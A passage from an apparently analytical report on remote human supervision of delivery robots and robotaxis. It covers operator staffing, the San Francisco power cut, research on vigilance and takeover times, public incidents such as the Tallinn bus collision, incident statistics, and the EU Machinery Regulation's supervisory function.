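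The Haifa researchers suggest that separate roles suit large fleets, because a person who only watches can cover more robots and the operator has less to keep track of. However, each problem then has to pass through another person. A combined role is faster and cheaper for a small fleet, but while the operator is helping one robot, nobody is watching the other six. The researchers acknowledge that the interviews do not show which arrangement works better.

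The handover delay matters most when a robot has to stop. If the observer takes five seconds to explain the problem to an operator, the example robot travels more than eight metres in that time. Observers therefore need the on-screen stop as much as operators do. If they can halt the robot before explaining the problem, the handover delays only the recovery.

Having separate roles for watching robots and answering their calls makes most sense where robots often fail to detect their own problems, for example in a new city or after a major software update. Once the robots reliably call for help, a full-time observer will find little, and the company would probably get more from a fourth operator who answers calls and does spot checks between them. The company could also separate the roles at lunchtime and combine them at night.

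### The San Francisco power cut

All these waiting times depend on robots calling for help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars needed the same kind at the same time.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It says that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to congestion in some cases.

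Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing with California's transport regulator. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand. The company reported these figures itself and says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The figures do not include how many cars were waiting for an answer or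 for how long.

The effect on emergency services is also uncertain. At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). According to the filing, emergency workers moved two cars themselves, but that count would leave out any car that blocked an emergency vehicle without being moved by emergency workers.

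A sidewalk fleet could face the same problem when pedestrian signals fail, snow starts to fall or a faulty software update reaches every robot. If 30 of the 60 example robots call at once, three operators need ten minutes to answer them all. The other 30 still make about one ordinary call a minute, so clearing the whole queue takes about 15 minutes. That estimate is optimistic for a power cut, because a robot that has just received an answer may reach another crossing without working signals two streets later.

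Extra staff would help only if they could start within minutes. Reducing the number of requests is quicker. Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars more context and leads to fewer requests. This handles the same request once for many cars, which saves a lot of work but also spreads any mistake to all of them. An operator who marks an area should see how many robots the change affects, and the marking should expire unless someone renews it.

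Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. The alert needs to trigger an action that reduces demand. Zoox told Senator Markey that when its remote staff are too busy, it can bring in more people, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. A delivery company could likewise stop accepting orders once the average wait passed, say, one minute. Waymo's service continued for almost an hour after requests surged. In the 60-robot example, doubled demand would have left about 15 robots waiting well within that time.

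Robots already on their way need somewhere safe to wait for an operator. A robot that may need help while crossing a road should reserve an operator before it leaves the kerb and stay on the pavement until one is free. Waiting for an operator may then delay deliveries, but it won't leave robots standing in traffic.

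## Whether operators notice and act in time

An operator who is free when a robot needs help still has to notice the problem, understand it and choose a suitable response. Psychologists have studied these steps for decades, mostly with students, volunteers and drivers in simulators. None were working operators of commercial delivery robots, so the results show which mistakes to expect from such operators but not how often they make them.

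### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators sometimes missed submarines late in a watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a plain dial. A pointer moved round it one step at a time and occasionally jumped two steps, and servicemen had to report each jump. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and more than one in four during the rest of the two-hour session. Later research has generally confirmed that attention declines during long watches, especially when the signals are rare and faint.

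Delivery robot operators can also watch for hours without anything important happening. But a street is more varied than a dial, and most operators also answer calls, so Mackworth's miss rates are not a good estimate of theirs. His finding applies most directly to people who only watch, such as the observers in some large control centres.

In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed evidence from earlier experiments on people supervising automated cars. Some experiments found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not. Automation frees some of the drivers' attention, and their situation awareness gets worse when they use it for other tasks. A remote operator always has other tasks, because each call from one robot takes attention away from the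 rest.

### Taking over after a failure

People who have not been doing a task are often slow to take it over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In a classic 1995 study, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps with decisions or makes them. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

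Such results suggest that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. This trade-off is known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this account in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The account rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and compared that order with the order of the results. In the table, 1 would mean that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

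| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of more automation during normal work is clearer than its cost after a failure. That cost appeared in only five of the nine experiments that measured it. The workload result was just short of statistical significance. In one of the 18 experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people reported a higher workload with more automation.

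Operators' performance after a failure seemed to suffer much more when the machine also chose what to do than when it only collected and analysed information. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the kind of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six appear to have measured that performance, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A delivery robot chooses and carries out its own movements, so its operator is more vulnerable to this drop in performance. An operator who approves a crossing takes part in one of those choices, unlike one who waits for alerts.

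Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that weaknesses in the simulation and measurements limit what can be concluded from the result.

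The effect is therefore reasonably well supported for novices on simplified tasks but still disputed for experts in complex workplaces. Delivery operators have more practice than the students had, but they may have to take over on a street they have never seen, with far less information than a control room provides. So a company should not assume training removes the problem.

### How long a takeover takes

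*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers, relates takeover time (how long a person needs to take over) to the time budget (how long the situation allows). If the budget equals the median takeover time, about half of all takeovers come too late, so a company should base its budget on slow takeovers as well as typical ones.

Experiments on cars usually give the driver another task and then interrupt it with a takeover request. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants in a simulator at Delft University of Technology went through nine takeovers on a motorway. They worked on a memory task until the request came, when their car was seven seconds from a collision scene. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people in another simulator had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take control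 before the automated car stopped driving, and a countdown showed the time left.

Remote operators would probably need longer than these drivers. The Delft participants had practised for ten minutes, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started driving. An operator may have spent the previous half hour on other robots. The drivers were also in the car, facing the road, whereas an operator has to open the right robot's cameras and work out which way it is pointing. In *Still Not Solved*, a review of research on remotely operated robots, Rea and Seo note that operators who turn to other tasks must regain situation awareness when they come back, which can delay the work and add to their workload.

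Unlike cars on a motorway, delivery robots can usually stop before asking for help, so what they do while waiting can matter more than how quickly the operator responds. At full speed, the example robot travels about 7, 13 and 20 metres in 4, 8 and 12 seconds. If it keeps moving towards an open trench ten metres ahead, an operator who needs eight seconds to understand the scene will be too late. If it stops on a wide pavement before calling, the same eight seconds only delay the meal slightly.

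Research on screens for remote assistance has mostly not measured whether operators notice problems and act in time. Wolf and Diermeyer list three earlier tests, with 13, 34 and 14 participants. All three used click-through mock-ups, as did Wolf and Diermeyer's own test. The results they cite are mainly scores for usability and acceptance, which can be high even if operators would respond too late on a live street.

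Companies could measure takeover time from their own logs, which can record when an alert appeared, when the operator opened the camera and what the first command was. Someone would have to review the video to judge whether that command was right.

### What people look at when they watch two robots

*Attune* provides recent evidence about the stage before a takeover, when a person is watching more than one robot. Twelve people recruited on a campus of George Mason University in the United States each watched eight minutes of recorded video. The screen showed three camera views for each of two wheeled robots with gripper arms, with one robot's views above the other's. Depending on the scenario, the robots did jobs in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

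An eye tracker sampled the participants' gaze 60 times a second. Afterwards, they replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained why they had switched views. A language model grouped the explanations into patterns, such as looking away once a robot had finished handling an object, and the participants checked the patterns. The aim is to give designers a profile of each operator's attention before a fleet goes into service.

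The researchers calculated an attraction score to find out which activities drew people's eyes from one robot to the other. The score is an activity's share of these gaze shifts divided by its share of the viewing time. For example, if a robot spends 10% of the time opening doors and that activity attracts 20% of the shifts, its score is 2. Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1. Driving and standing idle scored below 1, so they drew fewer shifts than their share of the viewing time would predict.

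This could be a problem for a delivery fleet, because its robots spend most of their time driving or standing still. A robot driving towards wet concrete looks much like any other moving robot, and one stopped on a crossing is unlikely to attract attention because it isn't moving. A lid opening on another robot might draw the operator's eyes away from either. This is only an inference from robots with arms working indoors, where driving posed little danger. Still, it would be sensible for the screen to mark a robot that has stopped in a dangerous place.

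The participants also differed in which actions attracted their gaze. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), though it was higher, from 0.54 to 0.70, among people who watched the same scenario. One participant was bored while a robot was stuck and became interested again when it seemed to have found something. This reaction would be worrying in an operator, who has to notice when robots are stuck.

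These differences may not be lasting personal habits, because each person saw a different combination of videos. Talking may also have changed where people looked. The researchers asked everyone to talk aloud to the robots to stay focused, and some talked continuously while others spoke only to give a warning. The participants' explanations are uncertain too, because one participant could not tell whether the replay helped with remembering or, in the participant's words, "makes me fake remember".

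*Attune* describes attention and does not show that supervision prevents accidents. The researchers did not count missed failures, and nobody could stop a robot because the videos were recordings. To measure failure detection, they would have to plant faults in some videos and record how many people noticed and how quickly. They would also need longer sessions, because eight minutes is too short to show the decline that Mackworth found.

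### When a robot asks for advice it does not need

A robot can also draw an operator's attention by asking a question. In *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested a strategy they call performative autonomy. The robot asks for advice it believes it doesn't need, to keep a person aware of what it is doing.

In two online experiments, paid volunteers spent eight minutes supervising a simulated robot that moved cargo around the International Space Station. At the same time, they did an easy, moderate or hard number task in another window. Every 80 seconds, the robot found one of its storage places blocked. It either dealt with this silently, asked a yes-or-no question about its own plan, or asked an open question about which option to take. Sometimes the screen went blank, and the volunteers had to say which of three places was blocked.

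In the first experiment, with just over 260 people, the robot always had the right action available. People named the blocked place correctly 62% of the time when the robot asked open questions, 60% when it asked yes-or-no questions and 44% when it stayed silent. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 43% knew it with open questions and 16% with the silent robot. The questions did not noticeably increase the workload that people reported.

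In the second experiment, with 318 people, the robot had faulty perception and made the wrong choice in at least three of five placements without detecting the errors. The table shows how often people knew which place was blocked.

| Number task | Silent robot | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| Hard | 38% | 38% | 57% |

Open questions helped people doing the hard task, who were probably paying the least attention to the robot. They had no clear benefit for people doing the easy task, and the three versions did not clearly differ for people doing the moderate one. Yes-or-no questions did not help this time, and people who got them with the easy task were about as well informed as if they had guessed.

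People also answered open questions faster than yes-or-no questions (an average of 8.7 seconds, compared with 15.9), and more of their answers led to the best available action (78%, compared with 54%). Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question takes more thought because people have to work out the right option and then compare it with the robot's. If the robot is wrong, they also have to reject its plan before choosing another.

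These results support asking open questions in camera checks, such as "What is coming from the left?". But Roy and colleagues point out that an open question does not reveal what is wrong in the robot's assessment. One solution is to ask the open question first and then show the operator the robot's assessment. If it differs from the operator's answer, the robot should stay where it is while the operator looks again.

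Even with open questions, more than one in five answers were wrong, although the robot waited for the answer and there was no traffic. The volunteers had little practice, so trained operators might do better. Network delay need not remove the benefit. *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency* cites earlier research in which the strategy improved team performance even with long delays.

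In a large fleet, such questions would have to be rare. If each of the 60 robots in the earlier staffing example asked one every 80 seconds, the office would receive 45 a minute. At 8.7 seconds each, answering them would keep six to seven people fully occupied. One question per robot every half hour would take only about 17 seconds of work a minute. The software could hold these questions for quiet periods, so that checking the operator's attention doesn't delay help for a robot with a real problem.

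### Is human control only nominal?

Remote operators tend to watch poorly and have little real control when they each have to monitor many silent video feeds for hours and catch sudden failures. Control centres can change these conditions with alerts, shorter watches, more active work and protection on board the robots, but the evidence for these remedies varies a great deal.

**Alerts.** With alerts, operators no longer have to find problems by watching, but they may come to rely on the alerts and stop looking for anything else. Suppose a fleet has 100 serious problems and an operator without alerts would notice 40 of them in time. If the software detects 90 and the operator responds in time to 95% of the alerts, they deal with about 86. If they also kept watching as well as before, they would catch four of the ten problems the software missed, for a total of about 90.

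In this example, an operator who relies on the alerts therefore deals with four fewer problems than one who has alerts but doesn't rely on them, and at least 46 more than one who has no alerts. If the software detected only 30 of the 100 problems, however, an operator who relied on it would deal with fewer than 29 and would have done better without it. To break even, the software has to detect 42. A company therefore needs to know how many problems its software misses. It can find out by comparing the alerts with other records, such as complaints, damage reports and random checks of video, but not by counting alerts alone.

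**Short watches.** Mackworth also had people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and the decline largely disappeared. But even when fresh, people missed about one jump in six, so on his figures breaks would only reduce misses from about a quarter to about a sixth. A delivery company could reasonably try having observers and operators swap roles every half hour instead of paying people to rest. But answering calls is not rest, so Mackworth's result does not show that swapping would work as well.

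The benefit of keeping people busy depends on the task. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of question made people more aware when the robot was right. When it was faulty, only open questions helped, and only for people with the hard number task. A company might also make operators drive a robot by hand for part of each shift. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* tested a comparable idea with 30 people, who controlled a simulated process while monitoring a gauge. The share of the session that was automated ranged from none to all, and people worked manually for the rest. Changing that share had little effect on situation awareness or performance in the main task, but it did affect workload and how well people monitored the gauge. Regular manual driving may still help operators maintain their steering skills, but the experiment gives little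 reason to expect it to make them more aware.

Operators can also stay active by talking to the robots, as all 12 participants in *Attune* did. The study had no silent group for comparison, so it cannot show whether talking improved their attention. One participant found that concentrating on speaking made it harder to explain the shifts of gaze later.

Eye-tracking software could warn an operator who has not looked at a particular robot for several minutes, but it would not show whether an operator who looked at the robot understood what it was doing. Participants in the *Attune* study were also concerned about privacy, and the paper warns that companies could reuse gaze recordings for workplace surveillance. It recommends telling operators what the data is for, limiting how long the company keeps it and deleting it after calibration.

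**Onboard protection.** Sensors that stop the robot automatically help most with sudden hazards, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. As calculated earlier, they could stop the example robot in about one metre, compared with almost three for an alert operator who is already watching. These distances are calculated from physics and assumed delays, not measured in an experiment with operators. If the sensors work, the operator no longer has to prevent a collision and only has to decide what the stationary robot should do next, which people can do much better because they have time to look.

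When the sensors do not detect a hazard, the outcome still depends on whether someone happens to be watching the robot's video. If the robot is three seconds from a downward step, the operator has almost no control over what happens, so the company has to reduce the risk in other ways, such as better sensors, a lower speed or a different route.

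## What public incidents show about remote control

Public incidents are a partial check on the experiments because they involve real robots, streets and companies. Useful questions about each incident are whether the robot requested help, whether a person was watching, what that person could do, and what they did.

| Incident | Did the robot call? | Was a person watching? | What could a person do? | What did a person do? |
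|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, October 2026: collision with a bus | After the collision, according to Starship | Not disclosed; Starship does not watch robots constantly | Move it off the road afterwards | Moved it to the kerb, according to Starship |
| Chicago, March 2026: collision with a bus shelter | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Local staff cleaned up |
| Los Angeles, December 2024: collision with a Waymo car | Not disclosed | Yes, reportedly | Steer and stop it | Reportedly had control when the car hit it |
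| Hollywood, 2022: robot crosses a crime scene | Not disclosed | Yes, reportedly | Stop or reroute it | Reportedly let it continue |
| Chandler, June 2026: robot enters a police operation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Fetch it; remote options not disclosed | A technician removed it |

### The red light in Tallinn

At about 6 pm on Monday 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot operated by Starship drove onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn, in front of a city bus. It was dark and the streets were busy. Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026) describes video from the bus in which the robot crosses without stopping. The driver brakes at once but has no room to steer round the robot, and the bus pushes it along the road. Several passengers fall to the floor or out of their seats.

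The city's transport company said that the light was red and that the driver and other road users had confirmed this, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Starship says the robot misread the signal, so the two companies agree that the light was red. Delivery robots in Estonia must obey red pedestrian lights, as people on foot must, under *Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus*, an amendment to the Traffic Act published in Riigi Teataja.

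The number of injured passengers is less certain. The transport company, the only source for the figure, said up to nine were injured. ERR News reports that when the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said yes, and the bus continued on its route. One passenger later complained about their health. Nine could still be right, because people who fall on a bus may not notice an injury until the next day.

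The companies disagree about what the robot did next. The transport company said the robot drove away before the police arrived. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said it contacted the office team, whose job was to move it off the road, and then waited at the kerb. It stayed at the scene for about ten minutes. Aaviksoo said the situation seemed clear to Starship because the bus had left and there was no sign of police or rescue vehicles.

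Both accounts could be true. A robot that moves to the kerb, waits ten minutes and leaves may still have gone before the police come, and its first few metres could look like an escape from the bus. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista gives a different order of events, in which the robot stayed for ten minutes and then contacted the office to be moved off the road. That could mean it stood in rush-hour traffic all that time. ERR's order is more likely because ERR quotes Aaviksoo directly. It also fits the summary in *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. The summary reports Starship as saying that its telemetry (the data the robot sends back) showed the robot waiting beside the road for several minutes. The full log should settle the order of events and show whether someone steered the robot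 to the kerb or only told it where to go.

The office team had little chance of seeing the injuries because the passengers fell inside the bus. The bus's departure was also weak evidence that everyone was well, since the driver and his control centre decided to continue partly to avoid blocking traffic. If a robot hits a vehicle with people inside, its operator should phone the vehicle's control centre or the emergency services instead of judging from the robot's video whether anyone is hurt.

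A Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a remote worker contacted the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The worker probably had an easier decision than Starship's team, because a pedestrian in front of a car is much easier to see than a passenger inside a bus.

Preventing the Tallinn collision remotely would have been much harder than dealing with its aftermath. Starship has not mentioned the robot calling an operator before it entered the road. Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from its position. According to El Cronista, he also said that its light sensor had not worked properly and that the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced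 its decision to cross. That last point is puzzling, because a bus then hit the robot. If the software had registered a green light and an empty road, nothing would have prompted it to call an operator.

An operator watching the robot would have had very little time to stop it. Suppose the bus's path began three metres from the kerb. The example robot needs 2.9 metres to stop if the operator takes one second to react, so an operator who began reacting as it left the kerb would have stopped it 10 cm short of the path. An operator who took three seconds would have been too late. The better time to intervene was before the robot set off, when a person could have checked the light by camera.

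Such checks would need far fewer people than the constant monitoring Starship says it cannot afford. Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* reports that the company's fleet of 2,700 robots makes 100,000 road crossings a day. At ten seconds each, checking every crossing would take about 280 hours a day, or 35 eight-hour shifts with no idle time. The company could limit the checks to junctions where the signals are hard to tell apart, or to the hours after dark. Operators would still approve some crossings on red, especially if nearly every request was safe.

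According to The Machine Record, Starship routed its robots away from the junction during its investigation and said the improvements would mainly be to software. It also promised to share its findings with the public and the police. In late November 2026, the register still listed only press reports, the latest from 8 November, and no document from a regulator or court.

Another Starship robot had hit a Tallinn bus in April 2020. In Rus.Postimees' *Невозможное возможно?*, the bus driver says that the robot was waiting on the pavement as he turned right, then set off and struck the side of the bus. A company representative who came to the scene doubted the driver's account but accepted it after watching the recording. No one was hurt, and the scratched robot continued its journey. After a collision, sending someone to the scene can therefore help establish what happened.

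### The bus shelter in Chicago

In March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago. No one was injured. Serve said that its local team cleaned up "as soon as we learned about the incident" and that the company was investigating and would pay for the repair, according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*.

Serve did not say how it had learned of the crash. The robot may have sent an alarm, an operator may have seen it happen, or a passer-by may have phoned. Serve also did not say in its statement whether software or a person was driving, or whether anyone was watching. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* describes footage of the robot afterwards, shaking pieces of glass onto the pavement. If the robot was driving at that point, it matters whether software or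 a person had decided to move it.

The local city council member, Walter Burnett, called for "consistent monitoring" of the robots. This might not have prevented the crash, because clean glass is hard to see on video. If the robot was travelling at Serve's top speed of about 11 km/h, with the same delays and braking as the example robot, it would have needed about 6.5 metres to stop. An operator would have had to notice the glass and start reacting at least that far away, though the distance would be shorter if the robot was travelling more slowly, as it may have been.

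After an earlier collision in Los Angeles between one of its robots and a man on a mobility scooter, Serve told the man that the robot had tried to adjust its path to his and then determined that stopping was safest, according to Hindustan Times' *Delivery robot ‘keeps blocking’ man in mobility scooter before colliding*. In the quoted explanation, Serve again did not mention whether a person was supervising the robot.

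### Collisions with a person at the controls

In December 2024, a Waymo car turning at a junction in Los Angeles hit a Serve robot that was crossing the street. According to press reports from the time, which cited Serve, a remote operator was controlling the robot. Video reportedly showed that the robot had reached the kerb, backed up and started towards the ramp when the car hit it.

A small steering error can matter a great deal on the road. If a robot misses the ramp, backs up one metre and drives forward again, moving at 0.5 metres per second each way, it spends another four seconds in traffic. It is not clear whether the operator in Los Angeles could see the car coming, or how delayed the video was, so the collision could have resulted from a poor view, a slow connection, an operator's mistake or the car's driving.

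A crash in Tallinn on 23 July 2026 is firmer evidence that collisions can happen under continuous human control. An operator about 15 km away was driving a taxi with a passenger on board, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. Police said the operator stopped at a red light and then drove through the junction, where the taxi collided with a car in a bus lane. Other traffic had blocked the car driver's view of the taxi. No one was injured, and the taxi company, Bliq, said the vehicle's systems had worked normally.

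A driver sitting in the taxi might have had the same collision, so distance may not have caused it. But the case shows why a company can't establish safety just by saying that a person was in control. It also has to show that this person could see the approaching traffic and had time to respond.

### Robots at two police scenes

In 2022, a Serve robot reached police tape around a crime scene in Hollywood. Someone lifted the tape, and the robot drove through. According to press reports, a remote operator made the decision to continue. The operator may have taken the lifted tape as permission, but the person who lifted it may not have had the authority to give permission. It would be safer for the operator to stop the robot outside the tape, ask an officer through the loudspeaker whether it may pass, and choose another route if nobody answers.

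On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash robot called Dot drove into an area that police in Chandler, Arizona, had closed off while investigating a possible weapons incident. Officers repeatedly ordered it to turn round. *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) reports that it stayed even when they set off a flashbang, a device that stuns people with light and noise. No operator was at the scene, so the police contacted DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot. Geo News (2026) reports that it left in a box truck. Both articles rely on the local television station 12 News, so they do not independently confirm each other.

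DoorDash said that Dot "stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene". The robot may well have done so after entering the closed area. But in the quoted statement, DoorDash does not say why Dot entered, whether it called for help or whether anyone in an office could hear the officers. Nor does the company say why it sent a technician instead of driving the robot out remotely. It may have lacked a way to do that, or someone may have decided that driving through an armed operation on delayed video was too dangerous.

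Here the police needed the robot to leave, so an emergency stop button would not have helped them, even though stopping is often the right safe state after a fault. Using any control on the robot's body would also have required an officer to walk up to it during an armed operation.

### Controls for police and bystanders

When a scene is dangerous to approach, the most useful control is a direct telephone line between the police control room and the robot company. A large identification number on each side of the robot would let officers identify it from a distance. The company's operator could then look through the cameras, agree on a way out with the police, and either drive the robot out or leave it where it is. The operator should also be able to mark the area as closed so that other robots avoid it. A hoax caller could use this line to clear a street of robots, so the company should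 call the police control room back before closing an area for long. The operator can usually hold a single robot in place before that check is complete.

Controls on the robot are more useful when people can safely reach it. Each of them invites some misuse.

| Control on the robot | What it lets a person do | Likely misuse | A sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call button | Speak to an operator | Nuisance calls | Let the operator end the call, but record any report of danger |
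| Emergency stop button | Halt the robot | Stranding it as a prank | Recess the button; send its location to the office |
| Brake release | Push the robot out of the way | Stealing it or pushing it into traffic | Brake when the person lets go or exceeds a slow walking pace |
| Police code | Make the robot back away and wait | Using a leaked code to steal meals or block a route | Issue a code for one robot that expires within minutes and cannot open the lid |

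In an Arizona lawsuit against Starship, a 73-year-old woman alleges that one of the company's robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). If a robot did behave that way, calling a phone number to stop it would be far too slow. The person on the ground might not be able to reach an emergency stop button on top of the robot, so there should also be one low on each side.

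A brake release would let people push away a robot that has stopped across a doorway or in a road. Two people could probably lift a 38 kg Starship robot out of the way, but heavier models need to roll. The release should work without a connection, because a robot that has lost its connection is among the most likely to block the way.

A trained person with a stop button does not remove every risk. In 2017, two driverless buses in Tallinn each carried an escort who could stop them. According to an eyewitness cited in ERR News' *No major incidents with driverless buses in first three days*, one of the buses still failed to give way to a police car with its lights flashing. The escort had to notice the police car and react in time, as a remote operator would.

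### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which failure was possible. For driving, companies sometimes publish the number of occasions. After the Tallinn collision, for example, Starship said its robots had made 11 million deliveries, travelled 24 million kilometres and passed over the crossing in question more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026).

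One collision in 4,000 passes gives a very uncertain estimate of the collision rate. If each pass carried the same independent risk, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about one collision in 700 passes to one in 160,000. The conditions also varied. If only 500 of the passes were in the dark with the pedestrian light on red, the other 3,500 provide little evidence of how well the robots handle that situation.

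The junction where a Starship robot collided with a bus came to attention because of that collision, so its rate of one collision in about 4,000 passes may not be typical. Estonia.ee gives a total of about 200 million crossings for Starship's robots. Even if this were the only bus collision among them, the junction would have the same rate.

A record without serious incidents has similar limits. Serve said after the Chicago crash that its robots had completed "hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 without a single serious incident". If that means 300,000 deliveries, the true rate could still be as high as one serious incident in 100,000, at the same level of confidence. The claim also depends on what Serve counts as serious. An organiser of a petition against the robots in Chicago told CBS News that people had reported hundreds of incidents through the petition. Those reports come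 from people with a reason to complain, and no public check shows how many describe the same event or a real danger.

Official records can miss incidents too. After the Tallinn collision, the Estonian Transport Administration said its accident database contained no casualties from accidents involving delivery robots, but added that people may not have reported some accidents to the police. An incident may also appear only in a local police report, as it did when a robot knocked over a woman at Arizona State University. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the report records a Starship employee asking for the injured woman's details so he could offer her insurance information and promotional codes.

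Registers collect incidents that would otherwise be hard to find, but they can also introduce errors. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) attributes the Chicago crash and a similar one in Valence to failures of the robots' navigation systems. In its published statement, Serve said only that it was investigating the cause. Counting this entry as a software failure would therefore rule out operator error without evidence.

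Comparing crash rates under human and software control would be misleading. If a company has people take over at busy junctions and leaves quiet pavements to the software, the operators will have more collisions per kilometre even if they drive better. A fair comparison needs similar roads, traffic and weather.

The biggest gap in public incident records is how often operators prevent collisions. When an operator stops a robot at the kerb in time, a passer-by sees only a robot waiting to cross. Suppose two companies each have one public collision in a year. At the first, operators stopped 99 of the 100 robots that headed into danger. At the second, only one robot headed into danger, and nobody stopped it. The public record is the same for both companies, even though operators at the first prevented almost every possible collision.

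## Judging whether the controls are good enough

Public incidents rarely show how often operators prevent harm, so anyone judging a company's controls also has to look at legal requirements and test results.

Laws on remote supervision can impose three different duties. The first is to have a control, which a company fulfils once the robot has, for example, a working stop function. The second is to have a person monitor the robot, whether or not that person is attentive. The third is to be able to act in time, which would require the person and the equipment together to halt the robot before it does harm. An inspector can check the first by pressing the stop control and the second by visiting the office to see whether anyone is watching, but checking the third requires measuring whether that person can act in time.

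### The supervisory function in EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the EU's Machinery Regulation, governs how manufacturers design and build machines. It applies from 20 January 2027 and will also cover Northern Ireland. The EU amended it in July 2026, but a later paper for a committee of the Northern Ireland Assembly gives the same starting date. Robots that manufacturers put on the market under the older machinery rules before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale.

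The regulation excludes vehicles covered by the EU's approval rules for cars and light vehicles. Those rules do not cover vehicles limited to 6 km/h, so the example robot probably counts as machinery. The maker of a faster robot should check with the national authority. A company that builds robots only for its own fleet still counts as a manufacturer.

"Where relevant", a self-driving mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely some of the time, receive alerts, and order it only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alerts about present and impending dangerous situations. No sidewalk robot could fully meet the alert requirement, because it cannot warn of a danger its software fails to recognize, such as wet concrete that it has classified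 as pavement.

Several commands in the earlier table, such as rerouting and remote driving, go beyond these limited orders. An operator who steers the robot is a "driver" under the regulation, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The validation signal is in effect a heartbeat, and the manufacturer chooses the time limit. It is less clear whether an operator who draws a path is supervising or driving.

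A supervisor may give orders through the supervisory function only when they can see the machine's working area and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this includes the order to stop, so a robot on a street whose video had frozen would have to ignore a stop command from the office. It is more sensible to read the condition as limiting only orders to start or move, but a manufacturer should get a testing organisation to confirm that reading before building anything.

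The regulation also forbids the machine to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The function can be active without anyone watching, but a lost connection probably makes it inactive. A robot halfway across a road might then have to stop there, even when continuing to the kerb would be safer. A manufacturer could argue that clearing the road is part of reaching a safe state, but the regulation doesn't settle whether it is.

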